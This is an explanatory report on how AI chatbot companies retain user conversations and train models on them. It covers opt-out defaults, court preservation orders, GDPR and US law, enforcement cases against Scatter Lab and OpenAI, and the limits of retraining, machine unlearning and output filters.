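**Flagged chats.** If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the company's terms, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. This applies even when the flag is a mistake, so a crime writer's question about poison could stay on file long after she deleted it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (18 May 2026) allows the company to keep banned content, or data from banned accounts, but gives no maximum period.

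Companies that store chats for longer don't necessarily train on them, but Anthropic reserves the right to train its safety models on flagged chats, as described earlier. OpenAI has a narrower exception for Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for more sensitive work. To strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, it may train on Daybreak sessions in a personal account even when the user has refused training. Google and Microsoft say that people may review chats for safety whatever the user's settings. Microsoft also works with outside research organisations, which can examine Copilot logs to study, for example, how people look for extremist content.

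**Data already used.** No company in the table offers to remove a chat from a finished model, but they differ in how they treat old chats that aren't yet in one. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so users have to delete old ones to withdraw them, and even that doesn't remove copies already de-identified. Anthropic's opt-out also covers stored chats, except in training that has already started, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

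Anthropic adds that it won't train future models on chats that users have deleted, and that the chats in its training pipeline are de-identified. To keep both promises, it must have a way to match a deleted chat to its de-identified copy, which would mean that the copy isn't fully disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI and Google have made the opposite trade-off, which exposes users less if the data leaks but gives them less control over it. Google, for example, can't delete a reviewed chat at the user's request because it has cut the link to the account.

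Google also states that its Gemini settings don't control whether it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. How much this matters depends on how thorough the anonymisation is.

**People mentioned in someone else's chat.** The Norbridge midwife's manager appears in her conversation but has no say over its use. The manager benefits if she refuses training, but has no setting to use if she doesn't. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, pointed out that Facebook's revised privacy policy explicitly includes information that others give Meta's AI about a user. Gizmodo quotes the relevant clause, which covers material that "you or others" send.

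Google acknowledges it processes data about people other than the user, for instance when a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact. It tells users to get permission before recording anyone, and Microsoft tells them not to share images of others without consent. Both rules rely on users to protect people the company has no relationship with. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, but they can hardly act on it unless they know a conversation about them exists.

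### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed, with exceptions for feedback and safety. At the end of August 2025, it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, which also covered its coding tool, Claude Code, when used through those accounts. The terms for business, government, education and developer accounts did not change.

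According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic users face a new choice* (2025), existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a switch for training that was already set to "On". Anyone who pressed the button without reading further agreed to both the new terms and the training. New users made the choice while signing up.

Users first had until 28 September to choose, according to *Anthropic Privacy Update* (2025). Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October, after which people had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, so adding one message to an old conversation brought it under them.

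Anthropic said that the data would improve the detection of harmful content and future models' coding, analysis and reasoning. Longer storage would support both aims, but Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement why it needed five years rather than, say, two.

Critics focused on the default. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, placed the change among industry practices that had raised concerns about user agency. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* called it a "quiet change". That seems unfair, since Anthropic emailed its users and showed a notice to everyone who opened the app. ChatGPT users can go years without seeing the equivalent setting.

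The objection to the pre-set switch is much stronger. Anthropic had already decided to interrupt every user and require an answer, so it could have shown equal "yes" and "no" buttons with neither selected. Setting the switch to "On" mainly added the data of people who weren't paying attention, and their permission is weak evidence of what they wanted.

The 30-day and five-year storage periods are also hard to compare because they seem to start at different moments. On Anthropic's current page, the 30 days begin when a user deletes a chat, and undeleted chats have no expiry date. Someone who refuses training but never deletes anything may therefore have chats on Anthropic's servers for longer than five years. Those chats stay in the user's own history, while someone who allows training also has de-identified copies in the training pipeline.

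### How much does a default decide?

King and colleagues argue that most people keep the default setting, particularly when it controls something they can't see. Experiments outside AI support this, although the size of the effect varies greatly.

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had completed an online survey whether they wanted to hear about other surveys on health. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48% agreed. When they had to tick a box to avoid contact, 96% ended up on the contact list. Part of the gap came from wording the choice as a request for contact in one case and a refusal in the other.

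Cookie notices produce even more lopsided results. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party tracking if sites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested notice designs on 40 people and found that moving the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

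A chatbot setting differs from all of these. Most visitors to a website want to get past the cookie notice, so the 0.1% partly measures how few people bother with it. Many more people would agree on a screen that requires an answer, like Anthropic's, even with no box ticked in advance. Some users would also be glad to help improve a product they like. Based on the experiments, a pre-set switch very likely raises the share of people who allow training, but we can't tell from them whether the increase is ten percentage points or fifty.

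Anthropic is unusually well placed to measure how the default setting affects users' choices, because it has used both opt-in and opt-out systems on the same product. It could compare the share of users who had opted in to training before August 2025 with the share who left the training switch on afterwards. A better test would randomly show new users the switch already on or already off.

The name of the setting may matter too. King and colleagues criticise the name "Improve the model for everyone" as an appeal to guilt, because turning the setting off seems to let other people down. They found no equivalent mention of the risks to the user.

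### What can users find out, and what do they believe?

Users who want to make an informed choice have a lot to read. King and colleagues studied six American developers, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market, to test how much an ordinary person could learn.

The team began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to anything about its chatbot. They also opened an account with each service to collect the documents shown during sign-up and in the settings. Six of the 28 documents came from OpenAI. The team labelled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's work. They avoided using language models for the labelling because of the risk of errors.

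The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, taking into account the change Anthropic announced that August. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy didn't mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their comparison table lists the company's default as "Not Specified".

Their findings on storage also need some care. The comparison table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely and the other three as not doing so. But according to the text, all six appear to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. "Indefinitely" can mean that a chat has no expiry date but disappears if the user deletes it, as in an ordinary ChatGPT history, or that the company keeps a copy the user can't remove, which is much more worrying.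 Meta's policy is vague enough to allow either. According to the wording recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, the company decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis".

The study's count of four companies that appeared to train on children's chats is also uncertain. It includes Amazon, which accepts users aged 13 and over according to the study's text but not its table. OpenAI has since added a control that lets parents with a linked account manage this setting for their child.

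A study of documents can't show whether companies follow them. King told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) in September that outsiders still don't know what data companies remove before training. Products also sometimes collect more than users expect. In July 2026, a security researcher reported that Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. The company promised to delete all user data uploaded up to that point, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Developers whose code contained passwords may still have had to change them, because someone could have seen them before the deletion.

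Surveys suggest that many people don't read these documents and that many misunderstand what they are for. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading the privacy policy, and 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52% of internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy must keep all their information confidential. People who believe this might assume their chats with a chatbot are confidential because the company has a privacy policy, even if it trains models on those chats.

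These surveys concern companies in general. For *"It's a Fair Game"* (2024), Zhang, Jia and colleagues interviewed 19 users of chatbots based on language models, and found that mistaken ideas about how the systems work limited people's awareness of the risks. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are. A more useful survey would ask a large sample of chatbot users whether the company trains on their chats, then have them check their settings. The share who were wrong would show how far a user's failure to object can count as agreement.

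### When a court stops deletion

Even companies with a clear deletion period keep chats longer when they have a legal duty to, and in 2025 this exception affected a large share of ChatGPT's users. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. They argued that chats the company was deleting might contain evidence, such as replies that reproduced their text. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

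The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and developers without a special agreement. A person who deleted a chat on 1 June would normally have expected it to be gone by 1 July, but OpenAI had to keep it in separate storage. OpenAI told users that the order didn't affect whether it trained on their chats. Switching off training didn't exempt a chat from the order.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company went back to deleting them within 30 days. It continued to hold some data created from April to September of that year for the case.

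A second dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept anyway. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced or drew on their work, and OpenAI proposed 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then argued that it should search this sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, because more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. If that figure is right, fewer than 2,000 chats were relevant.

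In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole de-identified sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The publishers also had a reasonable argument that a defendant who picks out the relevant evidence may miss some of it, and that chats without copied text help to show how rare copying is. The court relied on de-identification and on an order limiting who could see the material. The order is probably the more important protection, because a sample this large is bound to include people who can be identified from the details that remain. Those users were not parties to the case and could not withdraw.

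The preservation order did not cover business customers with zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI stores none of their data and so has nothing to hand over. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company offers developers similar terms and otherwise deletes their data within 30 days, with exceptions. In June 2026, however, Anthropic told organisations without data retention that they would have to turn retention on to use certain designated models.

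### Asking people first

Some projects collect conversations only from people who have agreed in advance. The best-known example is WildChat, which supplied the data for many of the studies described earlier. Before visitors could use its free chatbot, they had to accept an agreement that explained what the researchers would collect, how they would use it and that they might share it (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Visitors then had to confirm their choice on a second message, so nobody could take part by overlooking a setting.

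Users still give this kind of consent before the conversation, so they may later type something they would never have agreed to publish. With data donation, the method behind *Bowling with ChatGPT*, people decide whether to share conversations they have already had, so they can know what those conversations contain. But few people with years of history will reread everything before deciding.

Companies also sometimes choose to ask first. Google doesn't use recordings from Gemini Live, its voice and video feature, to improve its services unless the user turns on a separate setting, although it does use the transcripts by default. King and colleagues recommend opt-in for all training on chats. They also mention a technique from the Allen Institute for AI that lets data owners decide when their data is active in a model. That would go further than any refusal in the table, because it could also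 withdraw data after training.

The usual argument against opt-in is that the people who agree aren't typical users. WildChat acknowledges that many of its users probably worked in or around IT, since the chatbot was on a site for developers. Donation studies leave out anyone who doesn't hear about them, doesn't want the payment or has chats too private to share.

The size of this problem depends on who refuses. In an invented example, 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users discuss a serious illness they have. Under opt-in, 20% of the other users agree but only 10% of the ill users do. The company gets data from 180 other users and 10 ill users, so the share who are ill falls from 10% to about 5%. Under opt-out, 5% of the other users and 30% of the ill users refuse, which leaves 855 and 70 people, and a share of about 7.6%. Ill users are underrepresented in both samples, but more so under opt-in,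 which also leaves only 10 of them to learn from.

The company could give the 10 people's chats more weight, but this would also magnify whatever is unusual about those people. It could instead pay more people with serious illnesses to take part, but this would cost more than using ordinary users' chats and would still leave out the people least willing to share.

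## What does data-protection law require?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can train on chats without users' consent, but only if it has another legal ground and follows the law's other rules. The United States has no comparable national law, so regulators mostly rely on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Few cases have reached a decision. The best-known case, over Italy's fine against OpenAI, ended in March 2026 without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

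### How the GDPR applies to a chat

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When the woman with high blood pressure asks about ibuprofen, the chatbot company is the controller. When a hospital buys the same chatbot for its staff, the hospital usually decides what happens to the chats, and the chatbot company follows its instructions. This partly explains why companies leave business chats out of training by default. A user who mentions a friend in a private chat generally has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities, but the company still has duties, including to the friend.

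A controller must state a specific purpose when it collects data, and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. Training a future model is a different purpose from answering the woman's question. The fullest guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells regulators to expect the stated purpose to include some detail, such as the type of model and what it is meant to do. "To improve our services" would probably be too vague on its own.

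Each use of personal data also needs one of six legal grounds. Two of them matter most for chats:

- **Consent** has to be a free, specific and informed choice, which the person can withdraw at any time. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.
- **Legitimate interests** require no agreement from the user, but the company has to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest.

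Neither consent nor legitimate interests ranks above the other as a legal ground. OpenAI, which relies on legitimate interests, says it has completed a data protection impact assessment. Leaving on a switch that was already on, like the one Anthropic showed its users in 2025, doesn't count as consent under the GDPR, so a company that uses such a switch in Europe needs another legal ground.

People can object when a company relies on legitimate interests. By law, they have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. An opt-out switch that requires no reason goes further than the law does, and the EDPB counts it as an extra safeguard. The switch doesn't help people who appear in someone else's chat, such as the Norbridge midwife's manager. He can object too, but OpenAI asks for details such as a name, web addresses or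 examples of what the model wrote, and he is unlikely to have any examples.

The GDPR also lets companies keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires, but it does not set a number of years. OpenAI keeps training data for as long as "reasonably necessary" and reviews this periodically, while Anthropic keeps de-identified chats for up to five years. A fixed period is easier for users to check, but it can be longer than the purpose requires.

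Health data has stricter protection. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and a company can't rely on legitimate interests as an exception. Explicit consent would qualify, but a company that trains on conversations by default hasn't obtained it. In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

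Applied strictly, this would rule out many chats, since Zaman and Hoque found health information in 21% of the ChatGPT conversations they searched. Companies can reply that they filter chats first, but a medical chat is of little use for training without its health information. The EDPB notes that sensitive data has additional protection but does not resolve this problem.

### Would safety be a good enough reason?

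A company that relies on legitimate interests to train on all its users' chats, for example to make its chatbot safer, must pass three tests. Its interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest. Users' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

A legitimate interest should be easy to establish. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent and improving threat detection. "Safety" may be too broad a description of the interest, but "recognising signs of suicidal thoughts" is precise enough.

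Necessity is much harder to show. The company's best argument is that experts can't anticipate every failure, and the company could cite the improvement in BlenderBot's safety classifier as evidence. The best counterargument is that the company could find the failures in a sample of chats, or in donated ones such as WildChat's, and then have experts write the training examples.

The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would work "just as effectively" as training on users' chats. This standard helps the company, because invented chats are rarely as varied as real ones. But the EDPB also quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who thought an alternative need only "perform adequately". Under either standard, the company has to prove that the alternative falls short, and it will struggle to do so without a comparison between models trained with and without users' chats. No company has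 published such a comparison.

The last test weighs the company's interests against its users' interests and rights. In the company's favour, it deals directly with its users, so it can tell them about the training and let them refuse. A safer chatbot may also benefit those users, and regulators can take that into account. Against the company, people tell chatbots things they would tell few others, and some users are children. The EDPB says people don't necessarily expect a use of their data just because a privacy policy mentions it. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice found it "doubtful" that improving a product could outweigh the rights of users who couldn't reasonably expect the processing, particularly children. That case involved data about people's activity outside Facebook, so it is only partly relevant to chats with the company's own chatbot.

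Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with invented ones, letting people opt out without giving a reason, and waiting for a period between collecting the data and training on it. A company could also publish its balancing test.

Collecting less data helps with necessity, but it can produce a more sensitive dataset. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. To find 10,000 of them, the company would have to search about 20 million messages, but it could then train on the 10,000 alone, which is far less intrusive than training on everything. However, every message in the smaller set would be about somebody's mental health, so the company would be deliberately building a collection of the data that the GDPR protects most strictly.

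Training on a small, well-filtered sample of chats could still pass the three tests if users can easily refuse and an exception covers any health data in the sample. The case for training on everyone's chats is much weaker if safety is the only reason. If the company also wants the chatbot to write better code, it has to justify that purpose separately.

### Is the model itself personal data?

The rights to object and to erasure apply only to personal data, so they cover a trained model only if it contains some. In July 2024, Hamburg's regulator argued that language models store no personal data, because their weights hold fragments of language and the links between them rather than information about identifiable people.

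The EDPB took a different view that December, saying that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance both of extracting someone's data directly from it and of obtaining that data through questions, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

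This must hold for each person whose data the company used, so a low average rate of memorisation isn't enough. If most of the risk falls on a few people who pasted the same CV into dozens of chats, the model isn't anonymous, even if it rarely reproduces anyone else's words. OpenAI's statement that its models don't retain copies of training data doesn't show that they are anonymous either, because anonymity depends on whether somebody can extract the information.

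A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one, which an unknown number of people could attack with unknown methods. Regulators can look at how the company filtered its data, whether it used differential privacy, and how the model withstood attacks such as membership inference. Good test results show only that the model resists the attacks that testers tried. A company that can't document its claim may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

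What if the training was unlawful? The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- **The developer still runs a model that contains personal data.** Regulators decide case by case whether using the model is also unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interests for that use, the unlawful training counts against it.
- **Another company uses the model.** It should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. Riskier uses call for a more thorough check.
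- **The developer has made the model truly anonymous.** The GDPR then doesn't apply to running it, so the unlawful training does not affect its later use.

The rule for anonymous models could encourage a company to train first and deal with the legal problems afterwards. But regulators can still punish the company for the original training. They can fine it or order it to delete some or all of the dataset, or even the model, if that would be proportionate. They can take into account whether retraining would fix the problem.

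### The EU proposal to ease AI training

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's amendment to the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR were still a proposal in early December. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had been discussing the two parts separately.

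The member states changed their position during the talks. In their draft of 15 April, they rejected a new article on using personal data for AI, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Similar wording returned in a draft of 21 May, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

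According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the agreed text would add an Article 88bis confirming that companies can use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. People could object whichever legal ground the company relied on. Sensitive data could remain in training data only as an incidental leftover. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies and away from third parties.

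White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But under another new article, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would no longer count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes.

The privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) that under Article 88bis, AI companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights, and that the promised safeguards merely repeat existing law. KIberblick expects that companies would still have to balance their interests against people's rights, because the legal ground that Article 88bis refers to requires it. If KIberblick is right, the change would be smaller than noyb fears, but it would still make it harder for a regulator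 to argue that AI training can't be a legitimate interest.

For chats, the exception for sensitive data could matter more. It seems to fit a company that trains on everything and overlooks some health data, but not one that deliberately selects 10,000 messages about suicide for safety training. Even the first company might struggle to call health data incidental when around a fifth of conversations contain some.

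None of this is settled, because Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until then. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, but noyb lists Germany among the text's supporters.

### Scatter Lab's private messages

The clearest decision on training a chatbot with private conversations comes from South Korea. Scatter Lab, a start-up, ran two apps to which users uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, for an estimate of how the other person felt about them. The company used these messages to build Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student. It launched Luda in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later, after complaints that it gave offensive replies and exposed personal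 details.

In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, on Scatter Lab. It found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The apps' privacy policies had mentioned developing new services, but the commission decided that people seeking relationship advice could not have expected this to include a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

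Luda exposed people more directly than most of today's chatbots would, because it picked many of its replies from a database of about 100 million real sentences written by women in their twenties. It could therefore repeat someone's words without having memorised them. The part of the case most relevant to current practice is the commission's view of vague purposes, which resembles the EDPB's. Half of each conversation also came from someone who had not uploaded it and may never have heard of the apps.

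The penalty came to about 15 US cents per user. In June 2025, a Seoul court also awarded some of the people affected up to 400,000 won each in damages.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from using Italians' data. The Garante (2024) later explained that it was also concerned that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it after agreeing to make changes.

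The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It concluded that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also objected to OpenAI's unclear information for users, missing age checks and failure to report the fault. OpenAI also had to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media.

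OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, it annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

An Italian court overturned OpenAI's €15 million fine because of a GDPR rule on companies that operate across Europe. If a company has its main European office in one country, that country's regulator takes the lead. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so every national regulator could act. The company set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the fault, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. Italy's regulator, the Garante, argued that it could still handle infringements completed by then. The court disagreed, because it would have had to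 examine the infringements just to find out who could investigate them. The Garante should have passed the case on, as other national regulators did, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had a legal ground for training on chats. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), considers the outcome a defeat on the merits in practice. That slightly overstates it, because the Irish regulator can still examine the same conduct, though this may take years. In January 2025, an EU court ruled that the regulator had unlawfully refused to investigate a 2018 complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data. The Garante has temporarily taken its decision offline, and its page for the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now carries a notice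 about the judgment.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In those urgent proceedings, the court accepted legitimate interests as a legal ground for the training. People have less reason to expect privacy for public posts than for chats, so the ruling gives chatbot companies only limited support. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land.

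### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In February 2024, it warned that a company may break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to train AI on data it collected under stricter promises. Anthropic made its 2025 change openly, but its pre-set switch raises the question of whether the screen misled people about what they were accepting.

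The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition algorithms developed with users' photos. In 2022 it issued a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from a diet app. King and colleagues counted three companies that had to delete both data and algorithms, but found no such action over privacy against a large developer of language models. Losing a major chatbot would cost a company far more than losing a photo app's algorithm, so the FTC might accept a lesser remedy.

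The FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection inquiry that began in summer 2026. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly covering privacy policies as well as safety incidents. The inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law.

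Nineteen states have followed California in passing consumer privacy laws, but King and colleagues consider California's the strongest. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to know what a company has collected about them, correct it, delete it, stop its sale or sharing, and limit the use of sensitive information. Companies can't treat them worse for using these rights. Unlike the GDPR, the act doesn't require a company to have a legal ground before it collects data. The right to stop sale and sharing doesn't clearly cover a company that trains its own model on its own users' chats.

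A 2024 amendment to California law clarified that personal information can exist in an AI system that is able to output it. This is similar to the EDPB's position on what a model can contain, but California's test depends only on what the system can output.

Since January 2026, another California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The table compares the law's requirements with OpenAI's disclosure.

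| The law requires | OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data; no dataset or partner by name |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points, as a general range | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material |
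| Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any data | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain; no mention of trademarks or patents |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Partners provide access; nothing about payment or licences |
| Whether it includes personal or aggregate consumer information | Some data "may" include both |
| How the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
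| When it collected the data | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| When it first used the data | 2021 |
| Whether it uses synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI addresses nearly every item but gives very little information on most. The date of first use is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. One possible explanation is that the law only covers systems released since 2022. It is also odd that OpenAI says its training data "may" include personal information, since it acknowledges that it trains on users' chats and filters them imperfectly.

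The disclosure doesn't reveal how many chats OpenAI used, for which models, or how well the filters worked. The law requires only a high-level summary, so a vague answer may be enough. King and colleagues expected the law to have limited impact because it requires so little detail and is hard to enforce.

### Can a company take a chat back out of a model?

Under the GDPR, people can demand that a company erase their data when, for example, it no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after they object. Deleting a stored chat is simple unless the company has de-identified it and can no longer tell whose it is. In that case, the GDPR largely exempts the company from erasure requests unless the person can supply information that identifies the data as theirs.

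Removing a chat's influence on a finished model is much harder. Each training example changes many weights slightly, and every later example changes them again from the new starting point. A model with a single weight shows the problem. The weight starts at 0, and each chat moves it halfway towards that chat's value. Chat A has the value 8, so the weight moves to 4. Chat B has the value 2, so the weight moves to 3.

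Suppose the user who wrote chat A demands erasure. Chat A moved the weight up by 4, and subtracting 4 from its final value of 3 gives −1. But a model trained only on chat B would have ended at 1. The subtraction fails because chat A also affected how far chat B moved the weight. A real model has billions of weights and may go through thousands of training steps after the chat.

The only sure way to get the weights the model would have had without the chat is to retrain it without the chat. If the company used chats only in post-training, it can keep the pre-trained model and repeat only the later stages. These took less than 2% of the computing power for InstructGPT, but probably take a larger share for today's reasoning models. Even so, no company could retrain for each request. A company could collect requests and remove all the chats before training its next model, but the old model would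 contain their influence until the company retired it.

Machine unlearning tries to reach a similar result by adjusting the existing weights. A typical method trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. The company needs the unwanted text for this training, so it can't delete the chat first. Success is also hard to prove, because a model may stop repeating a fact that remains in its weights.

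Early tests were discouraging. Maini, Feng and colleagues invented 200 authors for *TOFU* (2024), trained models on facts about them, then tried to make the models forget some of the authors. None of the methods they tested worked well. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models put through unlearning with measures to preserve their abilities still retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The figure rose to 83% after the team rounded the models' weights to save memory, a routine step before release. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding removed many of the changes. These tests are two years old and used much smaller models than today's chatbots, but a company that claims to have erased a chat this way should have to show that the information doesn't come back.

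Output filters block certain replies without changing the model's weights. They take little work to add and take effect at once, so they are useful when a model has started to reveal someone's phone number. But a filter that looks for the number won't catch a paraphrase of the midwife's story, and a filter for a name also affects everyone who shares it. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake.

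| | Effect on the weights | Speed and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New weights, without the chat's influence | Slow and expensive | Impractical for single requests |
| Machine unlearning | Adjusts the existing weights | Faster and cheaper | Information may remain or return |
| Output filter | None | Almost immediate and cheap | Misses paraphrases and can block other people's names |

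The EDPB lists output filters and attempts to remove data after training as possible safeguards. It accepts that filters can make it harder to obtain personal data by questioning a model, but they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting it. A filter alone therefore can't make a model anonymous. Filters protect people better when the company keeps the weights private, because outsiders then have to use the model through the filter. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy without the filter, and neither retraining nor unlearning will change copies already downloaded.

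The EDPB's suggested waiting period avoids most of these difficulties. If a company waited a few months between collecting chats and training on them, and kept each chat linked to its account during that time, a user who changed her mind could have her chat deleted before it affected any weights. The company would have to train on slightly older data and store identifiable chats for longer.
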